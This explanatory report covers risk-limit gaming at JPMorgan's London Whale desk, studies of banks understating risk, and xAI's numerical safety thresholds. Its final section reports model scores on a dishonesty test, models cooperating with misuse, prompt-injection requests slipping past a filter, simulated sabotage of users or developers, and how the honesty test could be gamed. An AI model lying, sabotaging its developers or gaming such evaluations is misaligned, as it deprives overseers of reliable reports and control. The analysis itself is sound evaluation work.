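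Their criticism had some merit. Suppose a portfolio loses $5 million for each basis point that safe companies' spreads widen, and gains $1 million for each basis point that risky companies' spreads widen. CS01 shows a net loss of $4 million. But risky companies' spreads are larger and usually move further. If safe companies' spreads are 100 basis points and risky companies' are 600, a 10% widening adds 10 basis points to the first and 60 to the second. The portfolio loses $50 million on the safe companies and gains $60 million on the risky ones, so CSW10% shows a gain of $10 million.

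CSW10% is arguably a more realistic measure than CS01 for a book of this kind. It also shows far less risk for a portfolio that is long safe companies and short risky ones, which was roughly the CIO's strategy, and it assumes that the two groups' credit spreads move in proportion. If the staff thought CS01 was meaningless, they could have asked for a replacement before exceeding the limit, and then stayed within the new one. By late March the portfolio had breached the CSW10% limit too.

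The remaining two were stress limits, which cap the estimated loss in a set of bad scenarios, and stop-loss advisories, which require a warning when actual losses over a given period exceed a set amount. The portfolio exceeded both in March. The stop-loss measure depended on the traders' own valuations of their positions, and they were inflating those valuations at the time.

The bank had recorded about 170 breaches by the end of March, and it recorded another 160 in April. That is an average of about four per trading day from January through April, so most of them presumably came from the same few limits remaining in breach. The total therefore reflects how long managers tolerated breaches more than how many times they decided to allow them. The limits did not force anyone to reduce the position.

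The CIO had no limit on the size of its position in any one index, although JPMorgan's investment bank had such limits for similar trades. This gap mattered because VaR assumes that the bank can trade at market prices, but the CIO's positions in some indices were so large that its own selling would have moved the price against it. A concentration limit would have capped the position regardless of the VaR estimate. The existing limits also applied to the CIO as a whole, with none specific to the Synthetic Credit Portfolio.

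### The warning of a $6.3 billion loss

Another risk figure, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, came close to the eventual loss. In early 2012 the bank's analysts used it to calculate that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The measure was a new capital calculation for complicated credit positions that estimated the loss over a year at 99.9% confidence. It was not a trading limit, but a higher figure meant the bank had to hold more capital.

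Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, thought the results looked like "garbage" because they were two or three times the earlier ones. Given the CIO's own analysis, he found a loss of that size hard to imagine. The $6.3 billion estimate was close to the eventual $6.2 billion loss partly by luck. A 99.9% figure should be exceeded in only one year out of a thousand, so one bad year can't show that it was right. But the measure had risen because the portfolio had grown, and Weiland had good reason to investigate before dismissing it.

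CIO staff also looked for ways to lower the figure. The rules applied different capital calculations to different parts of the portfolio. In a March email about "optimizing" regulatory capital, the analyst who had built the VaR model proposed dividing the positions between those parts in whichever way required the least capital. Colleagues then warned him, on a recorded line, to be careful about putting such things in writing.

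This is some of the most direct evidence that anyone at the CIO wanted to choose a method for the result it would give. But an analyst's proposal does not show that the bank adopted it, and banks may legitimately arrange their positions to save capital where the rules leave them a choice. The subcommittee saw the proposal as an attempt to manipulate the measure, and the colleagues' reaction suggests that they at least expected a regulator to see it that way.

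### Manipulation or mistake?

The subcommittee concluded that the CIO had manipulated its risk models to show less risk and that the bank had allowed this, while the bank's task force found bad judgement and weak controls. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), published that July, called the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems "poor". The full report six months later added the details about the spreadsheets and blamed the Model Review Group for an inadequate review.

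Neither source is neutral. Cavanagh and his team worked for the company they were investigating. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force called its views on Dimon consistent with his own conclusions about himself, though it did say he could have better tested what his staff told him. Wall Street On Parade's *JPMorgan Puts Jamie Dimon Underlings In Charge of Investigating Dimon’s Failures* quotes the task force's warning that others "may also draw different conclusions" from the facts, and notes its acknowledgment that its mandate excluded legal conclusions. The senators were making a case for tighter regulation of derivatives.

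The two accounts disagree mainly about what to call the events. The task force itself found that the CIO had pressed the Model Review Group to finish quickly, and that the group may have sped up its review as a result and been more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

The timing of the new model's approval, the source of the request and the desk's use of the extra room under the limit all count against the bank. Work on the model had begun in 2011, well before the breach, and the bank had respectable reasons for it, because new capital rules were coming and CIO staff believed the old model overstated the risk. But the approval came in the last days before the temporary limit expired. The request came from the trading side, and the traders had already counted on savings from new models in their December plan for cutting risk-weighted assets. After VaR fell, the desk made its position much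 larger.

The evidence that anyone planted the spreadsheet error is much weaker. Dividing by the sum instead of the average is an easy slip, and no investigator showed that it was deliberate. But the pressure to approve the model probably helped the error survive. Because the error halved VaR, the people who knew the model best had no incentive to look for it, and the reviewers were in a hurry.

The most defensible reading is that the CIO gamed the approval of a model that also contained an honest mistake. The subcommittee's word "manipulated" fits the approval but is too strong for the mistake. The task force explained the mistake accurately but gave too little weight to how many errors and omissions favoured the traders.

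Regulators' formal actions leave the question of motive open. JPMorgan Chase disclosed that it signed consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC on January 14, 2013. It said many of the required actions matched what the task force and a board committee had recommended. In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to four American and British regulators, and it admitted breaking US securities laws. These settlements mainly concerned poor controls and the valuation of the portfolio.

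The valuations offer stronger evidence of deliberate distortion than the VaR model does. Credit indices have no single official price, so a trader estimates one between what buyers bid and what sellers ask. The CIO had usually picked a value near the middle. In late January, junior trader Julien Grout began recording values closer to the favourable end of the range, and sometimes beyond it. He tracked the gap between his values and the midpoint in a spreadsheet, and by mid-March the gap had reached $432 million. Iksil complained on a recorded call that it was becoming absurd.

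In July 2012 the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million, saying it no longer trusted that the traders had valued the positions in good faith. US prosecutors charged Grout and his superior Javier Martin-Artajo with hiding losses but dropped the case in 2017 without a trial, so no court decided whether the two had committed a crime. Still, a trader who tracks the difference between the midpoint and the number he reports knows that he is not reporting the midpoint.

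### Few hidden tails

Very little of this resembles tail-risk stuffing, in which VaR stays low until a rare disaster. The CIO's portfolio was losing money on most days by February, and the original VaR model showed its risk by mid-January. The traders collected fees for selling protection, which is the same kind of trade as selling a put, but the losses built up over months, largely because the traders held positions too large to sell.

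The first route around a limit, moving risk outside what the limit measures, played a part in two ways. Under the January strategy, the traders tried to reduce risk-weighted assets by adding offsetting trades while keeping the old ones. The position also grew in individual indices for which the CIO had no size limit. There is no sign that the traders chose those indices because the limit was missing; their strategy happened to require very large positions.

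Most of the episode involved the other two routes. Traders and analysts tried to influence the measurements when they pressed for the new VaR model, argued for CSW10% over CS01, looked for a cheaper way to divide the portfolio under the Comprehensive Risk Measure and reported flattering valuations. Managers dealt with the limits themselves when they raised the bank-wide VaR limit, left the CIO's limit unchanged after the model changed and allowed the CS01 breach to continue for months.

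The traders could not have approved a model or waived a limit on their own, so they needed cooperation, or at least inattention, from people whose job was to restrain them. Most theoretical work on VaR and expected shortfall examines what a clever trader can do within limits that the bank is assumed to enforce. At the CIO, better mathematics would have helped only if somebody had been willing to act on the results.

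### How the position came to light

Other traders noticed the position before the public or the bank's regulators understood it. The CIO had sold so much protection on one index of American companies that protection on the index cost less than swaps on the same companies bought one by one. Hedge funds traded against the CIO to profit from the difference. On April 5 and 6, 2012, Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a JPMorgan trader in London was distorting the market.

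The OCC had about 65 examiners working on site at JPMorgan. According to the subcommittee, the examiners learned the portfolio's size from these news stories. The bank bore much of the blame, since it had left the portfolio out of some reports and stopped sending others. But the OCC had received routine reports of the limit breaches and had been told in January that a new model was expected to cut the CIO's VaR sharply. The examiners did not ask why or review the model. The subcommittee later recommended that regulators investigate such model changes.

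On April 10, the CIO reported a daily loss of $6 million, then corrected it to $400 million about 90 minutes later. The bank at first played the matter down. On April 13, Dimon dismissed the press coverage as a "tempest in a teapot", and the chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, assured investors that regulators were fully informed about the positions.

In April the bank told investors that the CIO's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. On May 10 it disclosed losses of about $2 billion and went back to the old VaR model, under which the first-quarter average was $129 million.

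## How common is the gaming of risk numbers among banks?

Nobody has a reliable count of how many banks game their risk numbers. Statistical studies have measured average tendencies across many banks. They found that banks short of capital tend to report too little risk, especially in a crisis, and that in calm years banks have often reported too much.

These studies cover what whole banks report to their supervisors, because outsiders can't see how close individual desks are to their limits. A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Supervisors require more capital for riskier positions, and since the late 1990s they have let large banks measure much of that risk with their own models. A lower risk number therefore lets a bank hold less capital, much as a lower VaR gives a desk more room under its limit.

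Because researchers can't observe a bank's true risk or its motives, they look for situations in which banks would report the same risk numbers if they were honest, but some have more reason to understate them.

### Exceptions at banks short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, compared banks' capital with how often their losses exceeded their VaR. They collected 99% VaR figures from the financial reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

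A bank with a correct 99% VaR should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter of 63 trading days, however much risk it takes, because its VaR should rise with the risk. A bank that gambles because it is short of capital should have no more exceptions than a cautious one, unless its VaR is too low. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

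They found that a bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. That would be a large drop in equity for any one bank, roughly from 6% of its assets to 3.7%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the result implies that the bank under-reported its VaR by about 20%, which would reduce the capital it needs for trading by a fifth.

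The main doubt is whether these banks deliberately understated their risk or just had bad models. A bank that was unprepared for the 2008 crisis could have both lost capital and had a poor model. To tell these explanations apart, Begley and colleagues looked at banks near the edge of Basel's green zone. A bank with five or more exceptions in a year has to defend its model to its supervisor and may need more capital. A bank just below that cutoff therefore has more reason to report a cautious VaR than one that expects to cross it anyway.

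Banks on course to stay in the green zone averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks on course for the "yellow zone" above it averaged 2.38. Begley and colleagues found no comparable effect at the other cutoffs they tried. But a bank with many recent exceptions is more likely to have a bad model, which would keep producing them. With only 24 observations in the yellow group, it is also hard to tell a sudden jump at the cutoff from a steep rise.

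Most of the effect also comes from the financial crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and compared each bank with itself over time, they found no statistically significant link between capital and exceptions. Their study is fairly good evidence of under-reporting during the crisis, but weak evidence of it in ordinary years.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

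Loans allow a cleaner comparison, because several banks often lend to the same company. Each bank estimates the probability that the company will default within a year, and under model-based rules a higher estimate means the bank needs more capital. Honest estimates can differ if banks have different information or judgement, but they should not depend on how much capital the lender has.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested this with confidential American data on syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks share. The data covered 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they compared each bank's risk estimate with the median estimate of the banks sharing it. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

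The banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default probability, by an average of 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in capital ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates from weakly and strongly capitalised banks differed by as much as one percentage point. A difference that large matters because lowering the estimate for a typical loan from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the capital a bank needs for that loan by about a sixth.

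Reverse causation can't easily explain this pattern, because low estimates raise a bank's capital ratio. The link also remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out the innocent explanation that low-capital banks are always more optimistic. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, so these banks may have set rates using information they left out of their estimates.

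Plosser and Santos compared the banks' estimates with each other, not with later defaults, so the low-capital banks could have been right. Some of the banks were also in a trial period, when the estimates did not yet determine their capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, did have data on defaults. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Germany began to allow model-based capital requirements for loans in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample applied to use them. These banks moved their loan portfolios to the new rules in stages, so for several years a bank's default estimates affected its capital requirements for some loans but not for others.

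Where the banks' default estimates affected capital, they averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. Where the estimates did not affect capital, they averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of the loans defaulted. The banks predicted fewer defaults on the loans that turned out worse. The difference in estimates also appeared when two banks lent to the same company in the same year, one under each set of rules.

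The banks and their supervisors chose which portfolios to move first, so the two groups of loans may have differed in other ways. But the banks usually started with the loans they had the most data on, which should have made those estimates more accurate. The banks also charged more interest on these loans, an average of 8.9% compared with 7.7% on the others, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

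The interest rates are weaker evidence than the defaults. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from loan balances and company accounts, and a bank may charge more because its borrower has few alternatives. But the under-reporting was greatest for the safest-looking companies, for which a small cut in the risk estimate saves the most capital, and a lack of alternatives would not obviously produce that pattern. Theirs is the most convincing of the studies, because they compared the banks' risk estimates with what happened to the borrowers and found the same bias in each of five years.

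### Modelling choices within the rules

A bank may be able to report a lower VaR without breaking any rule. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines three choices that the rules leave open, using data on 17 banks from 2002 to 2019. The sample is largely the one that Begley and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Banks can calculate VaR using historical simulation or the Monte Carlo method, which generates random scenarios. Supervisors require a ten-day VaR, which banks can calculate directly or by multiplying a one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.16. Banks can also use more than the minimum one year of price history. The table shows the differences in reported VaR.

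| Option with the higher VaR | Difference | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | about 10% | Few banks switched methods, so the estimate is only weakly significant |
| Scaling up a one-day VaR | about 13% | The researchers inferred the method from which VaR the bank disclosed |
| More than one year of price history | about 50% | Only one bank changed its history, so this mostly compares different banks |

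Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to choose the more conservative options. The looser options did not noticeably raise a bank's chance of a penalty for too many exceptions, so a bank could usually use them with little consequence.

Banks can have legitimate reasons for these choices. Historical simulation, for example, is simpler than Monte Carlo and easier to explain to managers. It is also unclear which options are conservative. A long price history raises VaR in a calm market if it includes earlier turmoil, but lowers it in a crisis by including the calm years before. In an earlier summary of the project in *Risk Modelling*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2019) concluded that longer histories and scaling let distressed banks report lower or less accurate VaR, which is nearly the reverse of the later finding. The 50% figure is best read as the gap between banks that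 use different histories, not as the amount one bank could cut its VaR by switching.

### Banks that overstated their risk

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001), the first detailed study of VaR models in actual use, found that banks were too cautious. It used daily results from six large American banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. Correct models would have produced about 36 exceptions over the 3,640 bank-days, but the banks had only 16. At four of the banks, the average VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days.

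Deng (2006), in *How accurate are Value-at-Risk models at Canadian commercial banks?*, also found that VaR was "excessively conservative" at Canada's six largest banks. Deng later worked with Pérignon and Wang and again found that banks overstated VaR.

Some of this caution was probably an unintended result of how the numbers were calculated. The American banks' daily profits included fees from customers, which offset trading losses, but their VaR models left the fees out. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the rate of exceptions rose to about the correct 1%, though it hardly changed at the three most cautious banks. Several of the banks also calculated VaR separately for different portfolios and added the results, as capital rules required, which assumes that every portfolio has its worst day at once.

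Even these cautious banks' VaR figures were too low in a crisis. Fourteen of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, around the Russian debt default, and some were very large. O’Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis*, found the same pattern a decade later. VaR figures were very conservative before the crisis, and exceptions clustered during it. The banks studied by Begley and colleagues also averaged only 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, about a seventh of the expected number, but 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

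The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, and slow models explain part of the pattern without gaming. The rules require at least a year of price history, so VaR takes time to rise when markets become turbulent. But this delay alone does not explain why banks with less capital had more exceptions than other banks in the same quarter.

The penalties help explain that difference. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, pointed out that supervisors penalize banks for a VaR that is too low but not for one that is too high. A bank with plenty of capital can avoid the penalty cheaply by overstating its risk.

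A bank that is short of capital, however, has a reason to understate its VaR, because doing so lowers its capital requirement immediately, while any penalty is uncertain. In the period that Begley and colleagues studied, the rules set a bank's trading capital at three times its ten-day VaR, and up to four times if it had too many exceptions. Suppose a bank honestly estimates its VaR at $100 million, so that it needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. If exceptions later raise the multiplier to four and its reported VaR stays the same, it would need $320 million. That is $20 million more than if it had reported honestly, and by then it may find capital easier to raise. The supervisor can also make the bank abandon its model, so the full penalty may be much harsher.

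Concern for its reputation could lead a bank to overstate or understate its risk. It may overstate VaR to avoid publishing a long list of exceptions. But Begley and colleagues note that a bank has a reason to understate its risk if it fears its lenders will withdraw their money. Neither motive has clear statistical support in these studies.

### When banks understate their risk

Banks seem most likely to understate risk when they are short of capital, have discretion over the model and face weak checks. The London Whale case met the last two conditions, but the pressure came from a VaR limit rather than a shortage of capital.

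The evidence linking under-reporting to need is strongest for the autumn of 2008. Begley and colleagues found that one standard deviation less equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions in the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, compared with about one more at other times. The effect was also larger at banks with bigger trading businesses, and after a fall in a bank's share price, when selling new shares is harder. Risk numbers are thus least reliable when supervisors most need to know which banks are in danger. In the 2022 version of their German study, Behn and colleagues also found more under-reporting at banks that had more to gain from it.

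A bank can choose a flattering estimate only if it has some discretion. Plosser and Santos found that the link between a bank's low capital and its low default estimates was weaker when the borrower was a public company, about which outsiders know more. In Germany, the mismatch between capital requirements and actual loan losses was worse where banks estimated the size of a loss as well as the chance of default.

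Mariathasan and colleagues have the most direct evidence on how supervisors' checks affect banks' choice of models. Where there were more supervisors per bank, banks with low and high equity chose similar models. Banks with little equity were also no more likely than others to obtain approval for a looser model, although they were 12% to 14% less likely to adopt a tighter one that required approval. Behn, Haselmann and Vig likewise concluded in their 2025 review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant.

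It is less clear how supervisors achieve this. In Mariathasan and colleagues' data, banks disclosed 252 approved model changes, about 60% of which lowered capital requirements. The data do not include requests that supervisors refused, so low-equity banks may have asked for looser models and been refused, or they may not have asked.

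## Which AI safety frameworks set numerical thresholds, and how have models scored against them?

Most frameworks describe their thresholds in words and use numbers only as evidence. The clearest exception was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in August 2025 published two scores that a model had to meet before release. Within a week it released a model that missed one, and in June 2026 it removed both from its framework.

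### Where the numbers come in

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all set thresholds that have no unit of measurement. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe their weapons thresholds in similar terms. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario.

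Testers still need numbers to decide whether a model fits the description. If a model beats expert virologists on a test of laboratory skills, for example, it could plausibly help a novice too. But the company has to judge whether that help would be enough to matter, and it will look at other tests before it decides. Google DeepMind formalizes part of this process with alert thresholds, which are test scores set somewhat below the level of real concern. When a model reaches one, the company examines it more closely, and people still make the final decision. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical capability level.

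Some thresholds contain a number. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and Anthropic ties its threshold for AI-accelerated research to the pace of progress. Companies also use numbers to define a catastrophe. In its August 2025 framework, xAI focused on events that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. These figures help a company choose which scenarios to study, but no test can show directly that a model has reached them.

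The start-up Magic had a much simpler trigger in its 2024 policy, which called for full testing for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Other companies' models soon passed that score. Programming skill is a poor measure of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, so the trigger worked more like a compute threshold, as a first filter.

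### xAI's two limits

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a private test that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Restricted questions concern critical steps towards a weapon, such as getting around controls on the supply of pathogens. The model's rate of lying on MASK, a public test of honesty, also had to be below 50%. xAI meant the first limit to reduce misuse and the second to reduce the risk of people losing control of an AI system.

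Both limits are required scores for a model's behaviour, and neither restricts its dangerous abilities. The framework lists four tests of ability, covering virology, weapons-related knowledge, laboratory protocols and hacking, but sets no limit on any of them. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 answered 60% of the text questions on the virology test correctly, while human experts average 22%. xAI said it added filters against weapons-related requests because of the model's biological abilities, but it did so by its own judgement, as no number in the framework required them.

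### What MASK measures

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) uses 1,000 questions to check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. For example, the tester might tell a model to act as a salesman for a vitamin that supposedly cures flu, and a customer asks whether it works. The tester then asks the model about the vitamin in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. The model has lied if it told the customer that the vitamin cures flu but consistently believes that it does not. If it wrongly believes that the vitamin works, it has made a mistake but has not lied.

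xAI calculates the dishonesty rate as

$$\text{dishonesty rate} = \frac{\text{questions where the model contradicts a consistent belief}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A lower rate does not always reflect greater honesty, because questions on which the model has no consistent belief count in the denominator but can't count as lies. If a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts half of them, its rate is 40%. If it has consistent beliefs on only 600 and still contradicts half, its rate is 30%. There is no sign that xAI exploited this.

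Critics mainly complain that MASK has little to do with catastrophic risk. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely, which is plausible. But the usual worry about loss of control is that a model will deceive its developers to pursue its own aims, while MASK mostly tests whether a model will say something false when someone pushes it to. A model that refuses to play a dishonest salesman could still hide sabotage from its developers, and one that agrees could be harmless because it was only following instructions.

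The level of the limit is also hard to defend, because a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. xAI did not explain why it chose one half, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the number "comically bad".

### The scores

xAI reports its results in model cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety. Its card for Grok 4 has the same date as the framework. A higher score followed in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), and scores on both sides of the limit in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) put that model just below the limit. The 2026 figures are much lower, but they come from altered versions of the test. They appear in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

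| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Test | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | 43% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | 71.9% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 47% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 63% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 49% | MASK | 50% |
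| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 46% | MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 7, 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 14, 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | None published |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | None published |

"Reasoning" means the model works through a problem before it answers. Grok 4.6 is no longer the newest model, since Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* also lists Grok 4.7.

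Grok 4 was already on the market when xAI published the limit. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported in July that the model had come out without the usual safety document. xAI therefore probably knew about Grok 4's 43% score when it set the limit at 50%. The company may have chosen 50% because its best model could already meet that limit, or because it is a round number. In either case, Grok 4 did not have to improve to meet the limit.

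### A breach after six days

The next model, Grok Code Fast 1, was built for programming and lied on 71.9% of the questions. In the model card, xAI compared this rate with Grok 4's but not with the limit. It suggested that the rate was partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer everything except clearly malicious requests. xAI was not seriously concerned, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

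The framework made no exception for specialised models, and xAI acknowledged in the same card that customers could use this one for general chat. The LessWrong post also questions why the risk of losing control should not apply to programming agents. These agents run commands on real computers, so a dishonest one could arguably do more damage than a dishonest chatbot.

This is a fairly clear case of the third route around a limit, in which the number is accurate but the company carries on as if the limit were not binding. xAI published the score, so anyone could compare it with the framework, and it did not appear to adjust the test to get a better result.

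Grok 4 Fast is harder to classify because it passed with reasoning and failed without it, and the framework did not specify whether every version of a model had to pass. xAI also tried telling the model to be truthful, in three sentences added to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without.

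The test is therefore easy to game. A developer could run it with an honesty instruction and then release the model without one, and the reported rate might be less than half the released model's rate. xAI instead reported the higher rates in its main results and disclosed that the released model's system prompt had no explicit instruction against deception. It advised customers who needed truthful answers to add one. This is good evidence that xAI was not trying very hard to meet the threshold, although leaving out the instruction seems inconsistent with the August framework, which lists honesty instructions among the company's safeguards.

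### Just under the limit

Grok 4.1's score of 49% looks more suspicious than 71.9%, but it proves less. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a rate near one half is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. If the questions are a random sample of the situations that matter, a model with a true rate of 51% would score below 50% about one time in four. The test can't tell a model that is barely acceptable from one that is barely unacceptable.

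A model could end up at 49% in at least three ways. xAI might have adjusted the test or the model until it passed, it might have been lucky, or the limit might have worked as intended. xAI says that it trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and that this lowered the rate, so without the limit the company might have released a less honest model. xAI has not published how often it ran the test, how earlier versions of the model scored or what staff did after a failure, which an investigator would want to know to choose between these explanations. Its results for Grok 4 Fast make deliberate adjustment less likely, because an honesty instruction would probably have put the rate much further below the limit.

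The limit also did not prevent honesty from getting worse within the permitted range. Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4. Its rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users' wrong answers, was 19% with reasoning and 23% without, up from 7% for Grok 4. xAI had named sycophancy as a risk in its framework but set no limit on it.

### Two changes to the test

xAI (2025) kept both limits unchanged in a new framework dated December 30, 2025, written to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. Once the law took effect two days later, breaking a published framework, as xAI had done with Grok Code Fast 1, carried legal risk as well as embarrassment.

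Grok 4.20 is the only model in the table from the six months that followed. Its rate was 27% on a version of MASK that xAI said it had modified, without explaining how. The card gives Grok 4's rate as 43%, the same as before, so xAI may have compared Grok 4.20's result on the modified test with Grok 4's result on the original. Some of the apparent improvement could come from the change of test.

xAI thought that the model might be more honest because it had become better at following instructions. It gave the same explanation for a less welcome result. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4. If xAI is right, the same change in the model improved the measure that had a limit and worsened one that did not. Its results on two other tests also looked worse than Grok 4's. It carried out 30% of harmful tasks on a test of AI agents,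 up from 14%, and attackers managed to hijack it in 33% of attempts, up from 2%. But in simulated scenarios it was less likely to sabotage its users or xAI, which is probably closer to what people fear from loss of control than anything in MASK.

xAI's new framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026, no longer mentions MASK or either numerical limit (xAI, 2026). It refers instead to "risk tiers", safety margins and an overall judgement based on all the evidence. xAI did not explain in the framework why it dropped the numbers.

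Two weeks later, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 had a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, which does not count a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. xAI described the result as a release indicator rather than a pass-or-fail criterion.

The new grading is well justified, since an actor who reads out a false line is not lying, and critics had reason to doubt that the original test measured dangerous deception. But the correction also implies that the scores subject to the 50% limit partly reflected models' willingness to play along with a scenario. When JPMorgan Chase changed its VaR model in 2025, it disclosed how much the change had lowered the figure. xAI has not published Grok 4.5's MASK score under the old grading or older models' scores under the new one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fall from 27% to 0.67% reflects better behaviour,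 more lenient grading or both.

xAI had already dropped the limit when it introduced the new grading, so it had no published number left to satisfy. That makes gaming a less likely explanation for the new grading, although xAI may have planned the two changes together.

### The biology and chemistry limit

xAI's model cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast do not give separate results for dangerous biology and chemistry questions, so it is harder to check whether the company met its limit for them. The cards report results on a broader set of harmful requests, and the models answered almost none of those.

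The Grok 4.1 card comes closer, reporting how often restricted questions got past xAI's input filter, a separate program that screens requests before the model answers. The filter missed 3% of biology questions and no chemistry questions, which is within the framework's 5% limit. When testers disguised the requests using prompt injection, it missed 20% of biology questions and 12% of chemistry questions. The framework did not specify whether the limit applied to disguised requests, and the model might still refuse questions that the filter missed. A company and a critic could therefore disagree about whether the same results met the limit.

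In that card, xAI also corrected an error that had made its earlier models look safer. Its broader test of harmful requests was supposed to cover six languages, but for previous cards the company had run only the English questions. With all six, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests with reasoning and 5% without, whereas earlier models had scored close to zero. This looks like an honest error and a justified correction, since xAI disclosed it and the numbers got worse. It also shows that a company can unintentionally publish a misleading safety score for months.

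By July 2026 xAI was reporting that Grok 4.5, with all its safeguards on, refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests. For Grok 4.6 both figures were 100%. The old limit was based on different tests, but these results would have met it comfortably. xAI thus dropped its numerical limits when, judging by its reported results, it had little obvious need to.

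### The case for setting numbers anyway

xAI's experience is a better argument against arbitrary numbers than against numbers in general. Koessler and colleagues propose a way to choose them. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out what level of capability would push the risk above that amount.

Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm can illustrate this, again with 1,000 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $10 million of damage per success. If society will accept at most $50 million a year of additional harm from a new model, the success rate may rise by

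$$\frac{\$50\text{ million}}{1{,}000 \times \$10\text{ million}} = 0.5\%$$

or half a percentage point, to 1.5%. The capability threshold is then the level of skill at which a model would raise attackers' success rate by that much. Testers could estimate it by comparing people who attempt parts of an attack with and without the model's help, and could set an alert score somewhat lower.

A threshold chosen this way has a stated reason, so outsiders can challenge the assumptions. The company can also apply the same tolerance for harm to cyberattacks and biological weapons, instead of being strict about whichever risk is easiest to test. The company can't make this calculation for MASK, because nobody has shown how much more likely loss of control becomes when a model's dishonesty rate rises from 49% to 51%.

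The assumptions are uncertain, and the company has a stake in them. If the company assumes 500 attempts a year instead of 1,000, the permitted rise in the success rate doubles to one percentage point. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, but do not think the estimates are reliable enough to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. Companies could still game the thresholds under this approach, but some of the opportunity would come before anyone knows how a particular model will score.

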